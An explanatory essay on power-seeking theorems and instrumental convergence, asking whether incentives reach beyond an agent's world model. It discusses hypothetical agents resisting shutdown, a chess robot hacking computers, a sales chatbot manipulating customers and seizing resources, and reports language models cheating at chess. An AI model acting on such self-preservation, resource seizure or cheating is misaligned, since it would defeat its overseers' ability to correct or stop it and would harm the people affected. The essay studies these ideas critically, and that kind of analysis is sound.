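# Whether power-seeking incentives reach beyond the world an agent models

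## Agents, their models and the world outside

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. An agent here is any system, such as a robot or a program, that picks actions to reach a goal. The claim matters to people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) because it offers a way to predict what a machine will do without knowing its goal. Researchers have since formalized part of the claim in theorems about power, which they define as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They proved that, under certain conditions, optimal agents tend to seek power over the states of their environment.

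The word "environment" is ambiguous because an agent plans with a model of its surroundings, and that model may leave out nearly everything. For example, a chess engine runs on a computer that draws electricity from a grid, but it models only the board and the rules of chess. Do the theorems imply that the engine has a reason to act on the grid, or only on the board?

### Where the idea came from

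The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the chess machine a standard example. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described tendencies that advanced systems of any design will show "unless explicitly counteracted", including improving themselves, protecting their goals from modification, avoiding harm to themselves and acquiring resources. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a March 2008 lecture, warned that even a chess robot would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He reasoned that a robot that is off plays no more chess, so by its own standard almost any action that keeps it running is better than one that lets it stop. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument to a conclusion from two premises, that the goal is good chess and that a machine that is off plays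 none.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that some means raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, a superintelligence that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for such behavior, since people file tax returns without feeling any urge to do so. He also allowed that an agent may not find resources worth acquiring if it cannot get them easily or turn them into anything useful. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) found instrumental convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

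### A robot with two states

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state (or, in the example below, to each step), and the agent maximizes the total or average of these numbers over time. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state.

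*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its decision-making program distinguishes two states, battery high and battery low. In either state the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching finds more cans than waiting, but it drains the battery, and if the battery runs flat somebody has to rescue the robot, which earns a reward of −3.

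The chapter does not specify the other numbers. Suppose a step of searching yields two cans on average (none if the battery runs flat) and a step of waiting yields one. Suppose also that half of searches on a high battery leave it low, and half of searches on a low battery run it flat. With these numbers, the candidate policies compare as follows.

- A robot that always waits earns 1 per step.
- A robot that always searches spends two steps on average with a high battery, collecting 4 cans. It then spends two steps with a low one, collecting 2 cans and paying 3 for the rescue. That is 3 over four steps, or 0.75 per step.
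- A robot that searches when high and recharges when low collects 4 cans in every three steps, about 1.33 per step.

The last policy is the best one available. Working this out beforehand, by predicting where each action leads and comparing the totals, is planning.

The robot gets no reward for recharging, but recharging is useful because a charged battery lets it collect cans. It would be just as useful if the robot collected bottles or waste paper. This is a simple example of instrumental convergence, but even here the incentive does not arise for every reward. Waiting uses no charge, so if the designers rewarded the robot only for waiting, it would have no reason to go home to recharge.

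### What the model leaves out

The robot plans using a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. In this case the model is a small table with two states. The true environment is the real office, which has doors, carpets, people, and a socket that works because somebody pays the electricity bill. Sutton and Barto draw the line between agent and environment at the limit of the agent's control, regardless of what the agent knows. Anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, including things it cannot represent.

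Let p(s′ | s, a) be the real probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, and let p̂(s′ | s, a) be the model's prediction of that probability. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under p̂, but p determines what then happens in the office. The two may also be defined over different states. The robot's p̂ does not represent the electricity bill, so the robot cannot plan to get it paid.

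*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold all of it in his head, and he does not have to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is part of the real world she acts in. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it, and she is made of parts that the world can change. According to the survey, the best current theories of rational agency rely throughout on assumptions that fit Alexei. Physically, however, every machine is in Emmy's position. A chess engine plans as Alexei does, but it runs on hardware that people can unplug.

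### The chess engine and the dispute about it

A typical chess engine searches through the legal moves from the current position, then the legal replies, and so on. It scores the positions at the ends of these lines and plays the move that leads to the best score. The natural reward for chess is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Sutton and Barto advise against extra rewards for subgoals such as taking pieces, because an agent might find a way to take pieces but lose the game.

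A strong chess engine takes pieces and keeps its own pieces mobile. Material and mobility help in most positions, and they would still help if the goal were to win in the fewest moves or to promote as many pawns as possible. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* makes the general point that widely different goals can lead to highly similar strategies. But the engine makes no plans about its electricity supply. A power cut would end the game and a faster computer would improve its play, but no sequence of legal moves leads to either, and the engine's model has no state for them. This hasn't changed in the decades since engines became stronger than any human.

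An article from Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, describes a chess robot with a motive to break into other computers and use them for chess. The argument for this motive depends on the condition that opens it, "If the robot learns about the internet". Similarly, the premise that a machine plays no chess when it is off can guide a plan only if the planner's model represents being off.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Utrecht University research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, argues that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the search space for which its designers defined them. On this view, more computing power cannot, by definition, lead the program outside that space. The post grants that a program whose search space went beyond chess might well find the tactics Omohundro describes, and compares such a program to an armed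 drone that has been taught to play chess. It dismisses this case as begging the question, but the dismissal is too hasty. When a system learns its model from data, nobody writes down the search space as people do for an ordinary chess program, so its contents have to be discovered.

*Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on AI safety forums, makes a similar argument. It observes that a chess bot does not bait weaker opponents into mistakes or seek out more games. "Trying to win" is a fair description of the bot as long as one looks only at valid chess moves. Many utility functions (numerical scores for outcomes) look like trying to win on the board, but only a few would still look that way in the real world. The post argues that training on chess has no mechanism for selecting those few.

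A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, disagreed about why chess systems are safe, arguing that they do pursue goals but have so few possible outputs that one could list them all in advance and check that none is dangerous. The post's writer answered that the narrowness of the training environment matters more, because a language model that learned chess would have a huge range of outputs and still acquire no desire to win. Another participant emphasized what a system represents, saying that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, represents only the board and the opponent's possible moves, whereas language models train on enough text to develop complex pictures of the world.

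Despite the tone of these exchanges, both camps can accept that chess is a closed mathematical system, in which a program can play ruthlessly without affecting anything outside the game. One camp worries that the same planning skill, applied to a model built from human writing, could affect far more of the real world. The other expects that even agents with real-world training will pursue only local instrumental goals, tied to their tasks, unless the training rewards something wider. The behavior of chess engines cannot settle this disagreement, which is about what training produces.

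An agent's model determines what it can plan for, while its outputs limit how much it can bring about. Suppose a chess program could play only legal moves but had a model of its human opponent's nerves. It could choose moves to rattle the opponent, even with its short list of outputs. Now suppose an engineer connects an ordinary chess engine to a robot arm. The arm can knock over a glass, but the engine's plans are still only about chess.

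### Three kinds of domain

A domain-restricted agent is one whose world model covers one limited subject. Chess and proof systems are closed formal domains. Their rules define every state completely, and no outside event can make an invalid proof valid. Controlling those states does not by itself give an agent control over anything else. The MIRI staff member guessed that the vast majority of theorem provers are basically safe even under heavy optimization, but warned that the details of the implementation matter a lot. Bostrom's pi calculator has a purely mathematical goal but is not domain-restricted, so it is not a counterexample. Bostrom assumes a superintelligence that also understands the physical world and can therefore see matter as material for computers.

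Other agents have a model of some part of the physical world. Sutton and Barto's chapter gives the example of a bioreactor, a vat of nutrients and bacteria. The states are sensor readings and a list of ingredients, the actions set target temperatures and stirring rates, and the reward is the rate at which the vat produces a useful chemical. In a domain like this, power inside the model is already power over something real. Suppose an agent runs a cooling plant, its model records which chillers are running, and it can start a chiller. If a technician switches a chiller off to repair it, the agent may well plan to switch it on again, although nothing in its model represents the technician.

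Other models are general and learned from real data. A large language model learns to predict human text, which discusses computers, power supplies, off switches and people, and nobody specifies its list of states. When an operator gives it a chess task, it keeps the rest of what it has learned. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reported that some language models cheated to win when researchers had them play Stockfish, a powerful chess engine.

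### Incentives and side effects

People often confuse what an agent's planning favours with what its actions do. An agent has an incentive to bring something about when its model predicts that doing so will lead to more reward. A side effect is a change that the agent causes in the true environment but that its planning did not favour. For example, a chess engine warms the room and slows other programs on the same computer, and the can-collecting robot wears a track in the carpet. Neither machine would choose differently if the room were already warm or the floor were bare concrete.

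The difference appears when something in the office changes. If the office manager lays a mat over the worn track, the robot goes on collecting cans as before. If the manager moves the charging station, a robot with an up-to-date model will go to the new location, because its plan depends on reaching the station. Omohundro's warnings concern the second kind of case. He predicted that a system with a reason to modify itself would treat any barrier as a problem to solve and look for a way around it.

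One event can combine an action the agent's plan favours with a side effect. When the cooling agent restarts the chiller, its plan favours the restart, and any injury to the technician is a side effect. The older worry about harmless goals also combines the two. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, describe it as a worry that the side effects of pursuing such goals may be quite harmful. In the typical story, the agent takes resources because its plan favours taking them, and the people who needed those resources suffer a loss that the plan gives no weight.

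An agent can do great harm without any incentive to do it. For example, a controller that models only water temperatures can flood a basement. Harm is therefore poor evidence of an incentive. To show that an agent has a control incentive over some feature of the world, an investigator has to know what the agent's model contains and whether, in that model, the agent's actions affect the feature and the feature affects reward. The theorems about power describe what planning favours, so they don't apply to side effects.

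## What the power-seeking theorems prove

The best-known theorems about power come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They asked what an optimal policy usually looks like in an environment when the agent's goal is unspecified, so they held the states, actions and probabilities of an MDP fixed and varied the reward function. If an action is optimal for most reward functions, optimal policies "tend" to take it. This tendency is across possible goals, so an agent with a particular goal may not show it.

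### Measuring power in a small graph

The main example has eight states. The agent starts at a fork with three exits and can never return to it after leaving. One exit leads to a dead end, where the agent stays forever. The left exit leads through an entrance hall to two rooms, L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1, but from L2 it must return to L1 at the next step. The right exit leads through a similar hall to rooms R1 and R2, where the agent can stay in either room or move between them.

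Intuitively, an agent has more power in R1 than in L1, and more in L1 than in the dead end. Turner and colleagues quantify this idea. Let V*(s, γ) be the largest total discounted reward that an agent can expect from state s under a reward function R. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ. The average of V* over many reward functions measures how well an agent in s could do at whatever goal it turned out to have.

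This average needs two corrections. It includes the reward for s itself, although the agent has no control over where it already is, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Subtracting R(s) fixes the first problem and rescaling fixes the second:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E stands for the average over reward functions.

Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. In the dead end, the agent collects the same reward R at every step, so V* is R/(1 − γ). Subtracting R leaves γR/(1 − γ), which the rescaling turns back into R. The average of R is 1/2, so the dead end has a POWER of 1/2. From R1, the agent can remain there or move permanently to R2, whichever gives the higher reward. The larger of two uniform random numbers averages 2/3, so R1 has a POWER of 2/3. L1 falls in between, because when L2 has the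 higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step. The POWER of L1 is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.61 when γ is 1/2.

These values depend on how the rewards are distributed. If all the reward were certain to be in the dead end, the dead end would have the most POWER of any state. To claim that R1 is more powerful in some general sense, Turner and colleagues needed an argument that works for any distribution.

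### Counting reward functions

Their argument permutes rewards, which means assigning the same numbers to the states in a different order. For any reward function that makes going left strictly better than going right, we can swap the reward of each state on the left with that of its counterpart on the right (hall with hall, L1 with R1, L2 with R2). The agent can now earn on the right whatever it could earn on the left before the swap, by making the corresponding moves. The left now offers no more than the right did before, so going right is strictly better.

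Swapping twice restores the original reward function, so the swap never turns two different reward functions that favour left into the same one that favours right. Therefore, among all the permutations of any reward function (its orbit), at least as many favour right as favour left. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that right cannot lose.

Right can also be strictly better when the swap leaves the reward function unchanged. This happens if L2 and R2 each have a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, because the agent can stay in R2 but has to keep leaving L2. A similar argument shows that R1 has at least as much POWER as L1 for most permutations of any bounded distribution of rewards.

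"Most" therefore means most permutations, counted equally no matter how likely a designer would be to choose each one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

### Staying alive in Pac-Man

Few environments contain one branch that exactly copies another. Turner and colleagues prove a more widely applicable result for agents that maximize average reward over unlimited time, which corresponds to γ = 1. This average depends only on the pattern the agent settles into, such as staying in one state or going around a loop, and not on rewards along the way. If one set of these long-run patterns contains a copy of another, and neither set shares states with the remaining patterns that could be optimal, then most reward functions make it optimal to end up in the larger set. In particular, optimal agents tend not to settle in any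 given state if they could settle in others instead.

They apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the rules of movement but discard the usual score. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state that shows the final configuration of the maze. In their example, a ghost is close by on the left, so going left leads at once to one such state, while going in other directions leaves thousands of long-run patterns within reach. Going left makes sense only if the reward function gives that one final screen at least as much reward as anything else, and few permutations of a reward function do. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, though most of them look nothing like the real Pac-Man score.

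The agent in this example does not have to value survival for its own sake. Many of the outcomes it keeps open by staying alive are "game over" screens from later in the game, which it cannot reach if it dies now. The same reasoning applies to any MDP that represents shutdown as a state the agent cannot leave.

### Conditions and detours

The theorems assume finite sets of states and actions, an agent that observes the complete state, and a policy that is exactly optimal. The results for every γ also require exact symmetry, which irregular chance events can easily break. The agent must also be able to enter the two branches only through the two actions being compared. In the small graph, a hidden path from the dead end to R1 would violate this condition.

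The average-reward theorem needs symmetry only among long-run patterns, but it predicts only where an agent tends to end up, not how it gets there. For instance, a robot that follows an optimal policy will tend not to idle forever at the exact center of a room, but it may well cross the center on its way somewhere else.

Optimal policies do not seek POWER by definition, and an appendix to the paper gives an example in which they usually don't. An agent can go north or northeast. The northern state has a POWER of 3/4 and the northeastern state 2/3, because every worthwhile long-run pattern available from the northeast is also available from the north, along with one more. Yet with independent uniform rewards, going north is optimal with probability only 1/3, and going northeast with probability 2/3. For most goals the northern state is a detour, much as travelers bound for either of two villages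 on a direct road have no reason to pass through a distant junction just because it also connects to a third.

Seeking POWER does tend to be optimal when an agent must choose between separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. They also conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They do not prove this, or that a superintelligent agent would seek power.

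### Decision-makers that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument does not require agents to be optimal, which matters because real agents rarely are. The paper simplifies Pac-Man to three outcomes: the ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways.

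| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Four of the six permutations in the table favour staying alive. An agent that always picks the best outcome will follow this pattern, but so will many others. The pattern depends on being able to redirect the agent from death to survival by changing its parameters (here, its utilities). Turner and Tadepalli call such a decision procedure retargetable. If n different permutations can each redirect it, and no two of them produce the same result, then at least n times as many permutations favour survival as favour death. In the table, n is 2.

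Any procedure that chooses solely by the expected utility of outcomes qualifies. So does one that picks an outcome at random, though it must still act correctly to reach that outcome. A procedure that walks into the ghost regardless of its parameters does not qualify.

Turner and Tadepalli then consider Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items. Far more screens are possible after 1,000 steps if the player leaves the first room than if they stay. A planner that seeks the screen with the highest reward will therefore leave the room under most reward functions.

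DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no reward for collecting items can redirect it to the rooms beyond. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, where there is a sword, while the first room has only a key. If it stays for the key, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword will send it out for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, and so to produce agents with stronger tendencies to seek power. But the DQN case shows that reward in a room has no effect on a policy if the agent never gets there during training.

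### What training leaves open

A trained agent's goal may also differ from the reward function its designers used. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that training gives an agent some goal, which they represent as a separate reward function. They then consider the set of all reward functions under which the agent's behavior in training would have been optimal, which they call the training-compatible goal set.

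In the game CoinRun, the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin at the end of a level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit the training equally well. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar place a trained agent in a new state, where it can shut down or do something else. They assume the agent cannot return to any state it visited in training. The rewards of the states it can still reach made no difference to its behavior during training, so permuting them yields another goal that fits the training just as well. They can therefore repeat the counting argument using only goals consistent with the agent's training.

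Suppose one of these goals makes shutdown optimal. The agent collects the shutdown state's reward once, but it could instead go to some other state and keep revisiting it. If γ is high enough, the discounted visits add up to more than one full visit, so shutdown can be optimal only if its state has the higher reward. If the two rewards are swapped, the agent can collect the higher one repeatedly by staying on, so shutdown is no longer optimal. If n states allow this, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

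This is a proof and involves no experiment. Krakovna and Kramar treat shutdown more harshly than Turner and colleagues, whose agent keeps collecting the dead end's reward forever. They also explicitly assume that states and actions are finite, that rewards are never negative, and that training picks a goal at random from those compatible with the agent's past behavior. The result depends most on this last assumption. Many goals are compatible with past behavior, but a learning process may be much more likely to produce some of them than others.

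### When power cannot rank the options

All these theorems assume that rewards add up over time. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney instead uses finite decision trees and allows any utility function over the final outcomes. From each position in the tree, the agent can bring about a set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney supposes that we know almost nothing about the agent's utility function, so that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it values.

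If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the smaller set of lotteries lies strictly inside the larger, with room to improve in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger. This result applies fairly well to survival. By doing nothing, an agent that survives can usually bring about whatever would have happened without it, and it has other options too.

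But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what the agent will probably do. Consider four outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first position, because there it can rule out the bad outcome, while in the second it would still face a 1/6 chance of getting it. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. Neither position gives the agent more power in a sense that would predict its choice without some knowledge of its goals.

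The difficulty shrinks as the available power grows. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could do at least as well as it could in any other position, whatever its goal. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or would have to give up too much to get it. In a world of many competing agents, where power is always limited and gaining it requires sacrifices, Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little about behavior from instrumental convergence.

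### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems do not support the conclusion people often want to draw from them. Artificial agents would pose an existential threat through power-seeking only if many of them pursued power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity, a claim Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is much stronger than the claim that power would be useful. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, for example, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and so would not rob a bank to get it.

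Turner and colleagues prove results about shutdown and about being in a good position to achieve goals. Thorstad is right that an agent can put itself in a good position to achieve a goal, such as saving the whales, without disempowering anyone, and Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. Tarsney likewise observes that one person's power does not always come at another's expense. If a group of friends ordering pizza would all go along with anyone's suggestion, each of them has complete power over the toppings. Still, an agent that resists shutdown while pursuing a modest goal would be a problem for its operators even if it never threatened humanity.

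Thorstad also proposes turning the counting argument around by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave. Each state corresponds to something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders of the argument can accept this, but then the danger seems easy to fix. If they instead reply that a sensible agent would see Dreamland's states as much the same, they can no longer infer much from the number of states.

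I think the second answer is better, but it does not require defenders to stop counting altogether.

In their work on Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli also permute the values of a few features, the items the player holds, instead of the rewards for individual screens. With this method, a thousand states of counting sheep may amount to one option, and the result depends on which features the agent cares about, which the theorems do not specify.

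Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about how an actual agent will behave by permuting its values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives a possible set of values, but it does not follow that Thorstad could easily have ended up with them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more permutations that favour crime, but it does not make Thorstad more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, an agent that learned its values from reasonably good training may not need luck to accept shutdown, even if most permutations of its values would favour resisting.

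The best available reply comes from Krakovna and Kramar, who count only goals that fit the agent's training and so exclude permutations that training would have corrected. In situations far from anything in training, the agent's past behavior does not settle which goal it has. But this reply still assumes that training picks among the remaining goals more or less at random. People who learn not to rob their neighbors do not usually start robbing strangers when they move to a new city. Whether trained agents generalize as well is an empirical question that we cannot answer by counting goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a similarly limited conclusion from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, that randomly selected desires bias agents toward particular choices but do not guarantee them.

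Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of the argument, also examined Benson-Tilsen and Soares's older model, which divides a universe into regions and lets an agent move resources between them. They proved that an agent indifferent to a region will strip it of resources if this lets it gain more elsewhere. An agent that cares about the region will do the same if the gain exceeds the most it could lose there. Thorstad replied that designers could give the region where humans live a high weight, and the agent would then prefer to move resources into it.

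### The environment comes first

Each of these proofs starts from a set of states, outcomes or regions chosen in advance. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call their set of regions a universe, but they choose which regions it contains. The Dreamland objection works because adding states to the environment changes what most reward functions favour.

In Pac-Man, the theorem applies to the ghost because getting caught leads to a state of the game. It does not apply to the power cable of the machine running the game, because no state in that MDP represents the cable. When Turner and colleagues warn that an agent might stop its designers from deactivating it, they have in mind an environment that includes the designers and some means of deactivation. The theorems hold for any MDP that meets their conditions, and those conditions do not require the MDP to represent the physical world. People disagree about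 who or what determines the MDP for a real agent.

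## Which world the theorems apply to when an agent plans in a model

Alexander Turner, first author on the original theorems, argues that an agent's design and the real dynamics of its task determine the MDP, so an observer has no choice to make. He was answering critics who said the theorems depend on subjective modeling decisions. One of them, a commenter called Ofer, pointed to a small diagram in which an agent can go down to one dead end or right toward three. With independent random rewards and a discount rate near 1, going right is best about three times out of four. But if the lower dead end is really a million states that look alike to us, going down is best under nearly every reward function, although only our description of the world has changed.

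Turner used to agree with this objection but came to prefer a reply that starts from how engineers build an agent. They choose what it takes in and what it puts out. For Pac-Man, the states might be the possible game screens, and the actions might be numbers sent to the computer running the game. If the next screen depends only on the current screen and the latest action, these encodings and the game's code together define an MDP. Anyone who inspects the encoding can see that the "game over" screen after a ghost attack is not secretly 5 googolplex different states (a googolplex is far larger than the number of atoms in the universe). If it were, a reward function could tell all those states apart, and optimal policies would tend to run into the ghost.

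The reply doesn't refute Thorstad's Dreamland proposal, which would replace shutdown with a network of sheep-counting states, because the proposal would give agents a different problem rather than just redescribe the old one.

Another commenter objected that Turner had only moved the subjective decision to the choice of encoding. One could encode Pac-Man with three states: the start, death by ghost, and living happily ever after. Each direction then leads to one final state, so survival has no numerical advantage. The commenter granted that nobody would use this encoding, because an agent needs more detail to play well, and that a preference for simple models rules out the googolplex. Reasonable encodings between these extremes, the commenter added, would probably lead to similar conclusions about power. Turner answered that people can investigate which architectures get built. To make a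 prediction, they need the real dynamics, their beliefs about the architecture, and their beliefs about the reward functions that go with it.

Turner is right about an agent that already exists, because its encoding is a fact about that agent. Forecasting future agents still requires guessing how people will build them. In both cases, the encoding can leave out a lot. Turner mentions that the computer running Pac-Man might break down or be hit by a gamma ray, but doesn't think these events are worth modeling over the time it takes to train a policy.

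### The sales chatbot

Ofer gave a harder case, in which a company trains a chatbot to sell things and each episode is one exchange with a customer. The state is all the text so far, including anything the chatbot writes after the customer has closed the browser window. The chatbot can always write more, and different conversations never arrive at the same state. In the simplest version, where the text depends only on what the chatbot chooses to write, the possible conversations form a tree whose branches all have the same shape. Swapping the rewards on two branches then shows that no kind of message is more likely to be optimal than another.

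Turner agreed, and concluded that this environment has no convergent means. Ofer objected that a sufficiently capable chatbot might manipulate the customer, gain control of resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner replied that nothing is more capable than an optimal policy, and that Ofer had switched from an MDP about text to one about the wider world. In the text MDP, events in the world don't change which strings the chatbot can write. The chatbot is in effect filling numbered slots with strings, so it would be absurd to expect most reward functions over slots to favour taking over the world.

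In Ofer's more definite version of the example, the state records the position of every atom in a world like ours. The chatbot's strings appear in this world without a computer producing them, so there is no computer to unplug. The reward is the money the customer pays over a long period. Some string might get the customer to start a process that seizes most of the computers on the internet and produces enormous payments. If so, an optimal policy would send that string or another that earns at least as much. People could still interfere. For example, a bank employee who noticed the payments might shut down the compromised system, so the policy would have an incentive to prevent this.

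Turner objected that this was an argument about one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence concerns most reward functions. Ofer had not meant to make a claim about most of them, and doubted that they should all be counted equally, since developers are more likely to choose a reward with a short description, such as total payments.

These positions are compatible. Turner shows that reward functions over text histories, counted equally, favour no particular kind of message as a group. Ofer shows that a reward tied to real payments would favour taking control if some message could achieve it and doing so earned more than ordinary selling. Ofer does not show that such a message exists or that a trained chatbot could find it. Still, a company deploys its chatbot with a single reward function, and Turner's result offers little reassurance if that reward tracks the company's bank balance.

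### What a reward can tell apart

Ofer also objected that adding a log of every action the agent takes to any environment makes convergence disappear from the count. Each sequence of actions then leads to a different state, so the environment becomes a regular tree. It seems odd that the log could have this effect when it changes nothing else in the environment.

Turner accepted the mathematics. The diary does not change what is optimal under a reward function that ignores it, but it adds a huge number of new reward functions that give reward for particular sequences of actions, and these can favor any behavior. Counting all the reward functions in the enlarged set equally therefore favors no particular behavior, while the original reward functions still favor survival as strongly as before.

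The effect is easy to calculate for an agent that flips pixels, an example Turner uses elsewhere. Suppose an image has four pixels and the agent flips one at each of three steps. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", and its later choices don't change the image. If we assign utilities independently at random, how often is it better to start with pixel 2?

- If utility depends on everything the agent sees, a surviving agent can bring about 4 × 4 = 16 different histories and a dead one only 1. Survival is better with probability 16/17.
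- If utility depends only on the final image and on whether the agent is alive, survival offers 7 outcomes, because the last two flips either cancel out or change one of six pairs of pixels. The probability is 7/8.
- If utility also depends on which pixels the agent tried to flip, the dead agent has 16 histories too, and the probability falls to 1/2.

The image and the rules are the same in all three cases, but the tendency to survive depends on which differences can affect the agent's utility. The diary adds distinctions that are hardly needed to describe the physical situation. A domain-restricted agent has the opposite problem, because its model leaves out distinctions that exist in the world.

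### Replacing the environment with a map

Turner's argument combines the agent's encodings with the real dynamics, but an agent that plans relies on its own predictions. Turner warned that "model" in the phrase "MDP model" refers to the environment's dynamics, not the agent's beliefs about them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the dependence on a model explicit. Let M be a model, h the history so far, and U a function that assigns values to possible futures. The value of a policy π is

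V_M(π | h) = E_M[U | h, π],

the average of U over the futures that M predicts if the agent follows π. Now compare two policies that differ only in whether they start with action a or action b. The agent has an incentive to choose a if V_M is higher for the policy that starts with a. The real probabilities do not appear in this comparison. If M is wrong, a may turn out badly, but the agent still had an incentive to choose it.

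We can therefore apply the theorems to a planning agent by substituting M for the environment, as long as M meets their conditions. In a later comment, Turner moved toward a similar reading, regretting the emphasis on optimal policies for a reward function and suggesting that the theorems are more informative about goals defined over the concepts an agent uses internally to plan.

A domain-restricted model represents several real states as one, much as a road map shows a whole city as a dot. Researchers call this state abstraction. Let φ(s) be the model state that stands for the real state s. If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), the agent cannot plan to reach s₁ rather than s₂. The model can still predict perfectly at its own level of detail, provided that real states with the same model state have the same probability of leading to each next model state when the agent takes the same action.

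Engineers often merge states because smaller models make planning easier. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves which combinations of state and action abstraction can still represent good policies in any finite MDP. But an abstraction that is good enough for one task may discard differences that matter for other goals, and POWER averages over many goals.

### Ten trucks and two storerooms

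Suppose a warehouse robot must go through one of two doors and will stay wherever it ends up. On its map, door a leads to the loading dock, and door b leads to a choice of two storerooms. The three places have rewards drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each place is equally likely to have the highest reward, so door a is optimal with probability 1/3.

The loading dock is really a row of ten open trucks, each about to leave for a different city. A robot that planned over real places would have twelve final outcomes, ten of them behind door a. If all twelve had independent random rewards, it would choose door a with probability 10/12. The robot with the map still chooses door a only 1/3 of the time, because it doesn't represent the trucks separately.

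POWER changes in the same way. When rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the highest of n rewards averages n/(n + 1). Door a therefore leads to a POWER of 10/11 in reality but only 1/2 on the map, while door b leads to 2/3 in both. Because the robot plans with the map, it tends to favour door b, which leads to less POWER in reality.

In the reverse case, door a leads to one truck and door b leads to ten storerooms, which the map merges into two storage areas. The robot with the map chooses door b with probability 2/3. A robot that planned over the real rooms would also favour door b, with probability 10/11. Someone who watched many map-using robots with random goals might think they were seeking real power, but they favour door b only because the map also happens to show more places behind it.

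We can check this by changing the building and leaving the map alone.

| Real outcomes behind a and b | Chance that a robot planning over real places takes a | Chance that the robot with the map takes a |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 10/12 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 10 | 1/11 | 1/3 |
| 1,000 and 2 | 1,000/1,002 | 1/3 |

In general, if the map shows m places behind door a and k behind door b, the robot takes door a with probability m/(m + k), regardless of how many real outcomes each door leads to.

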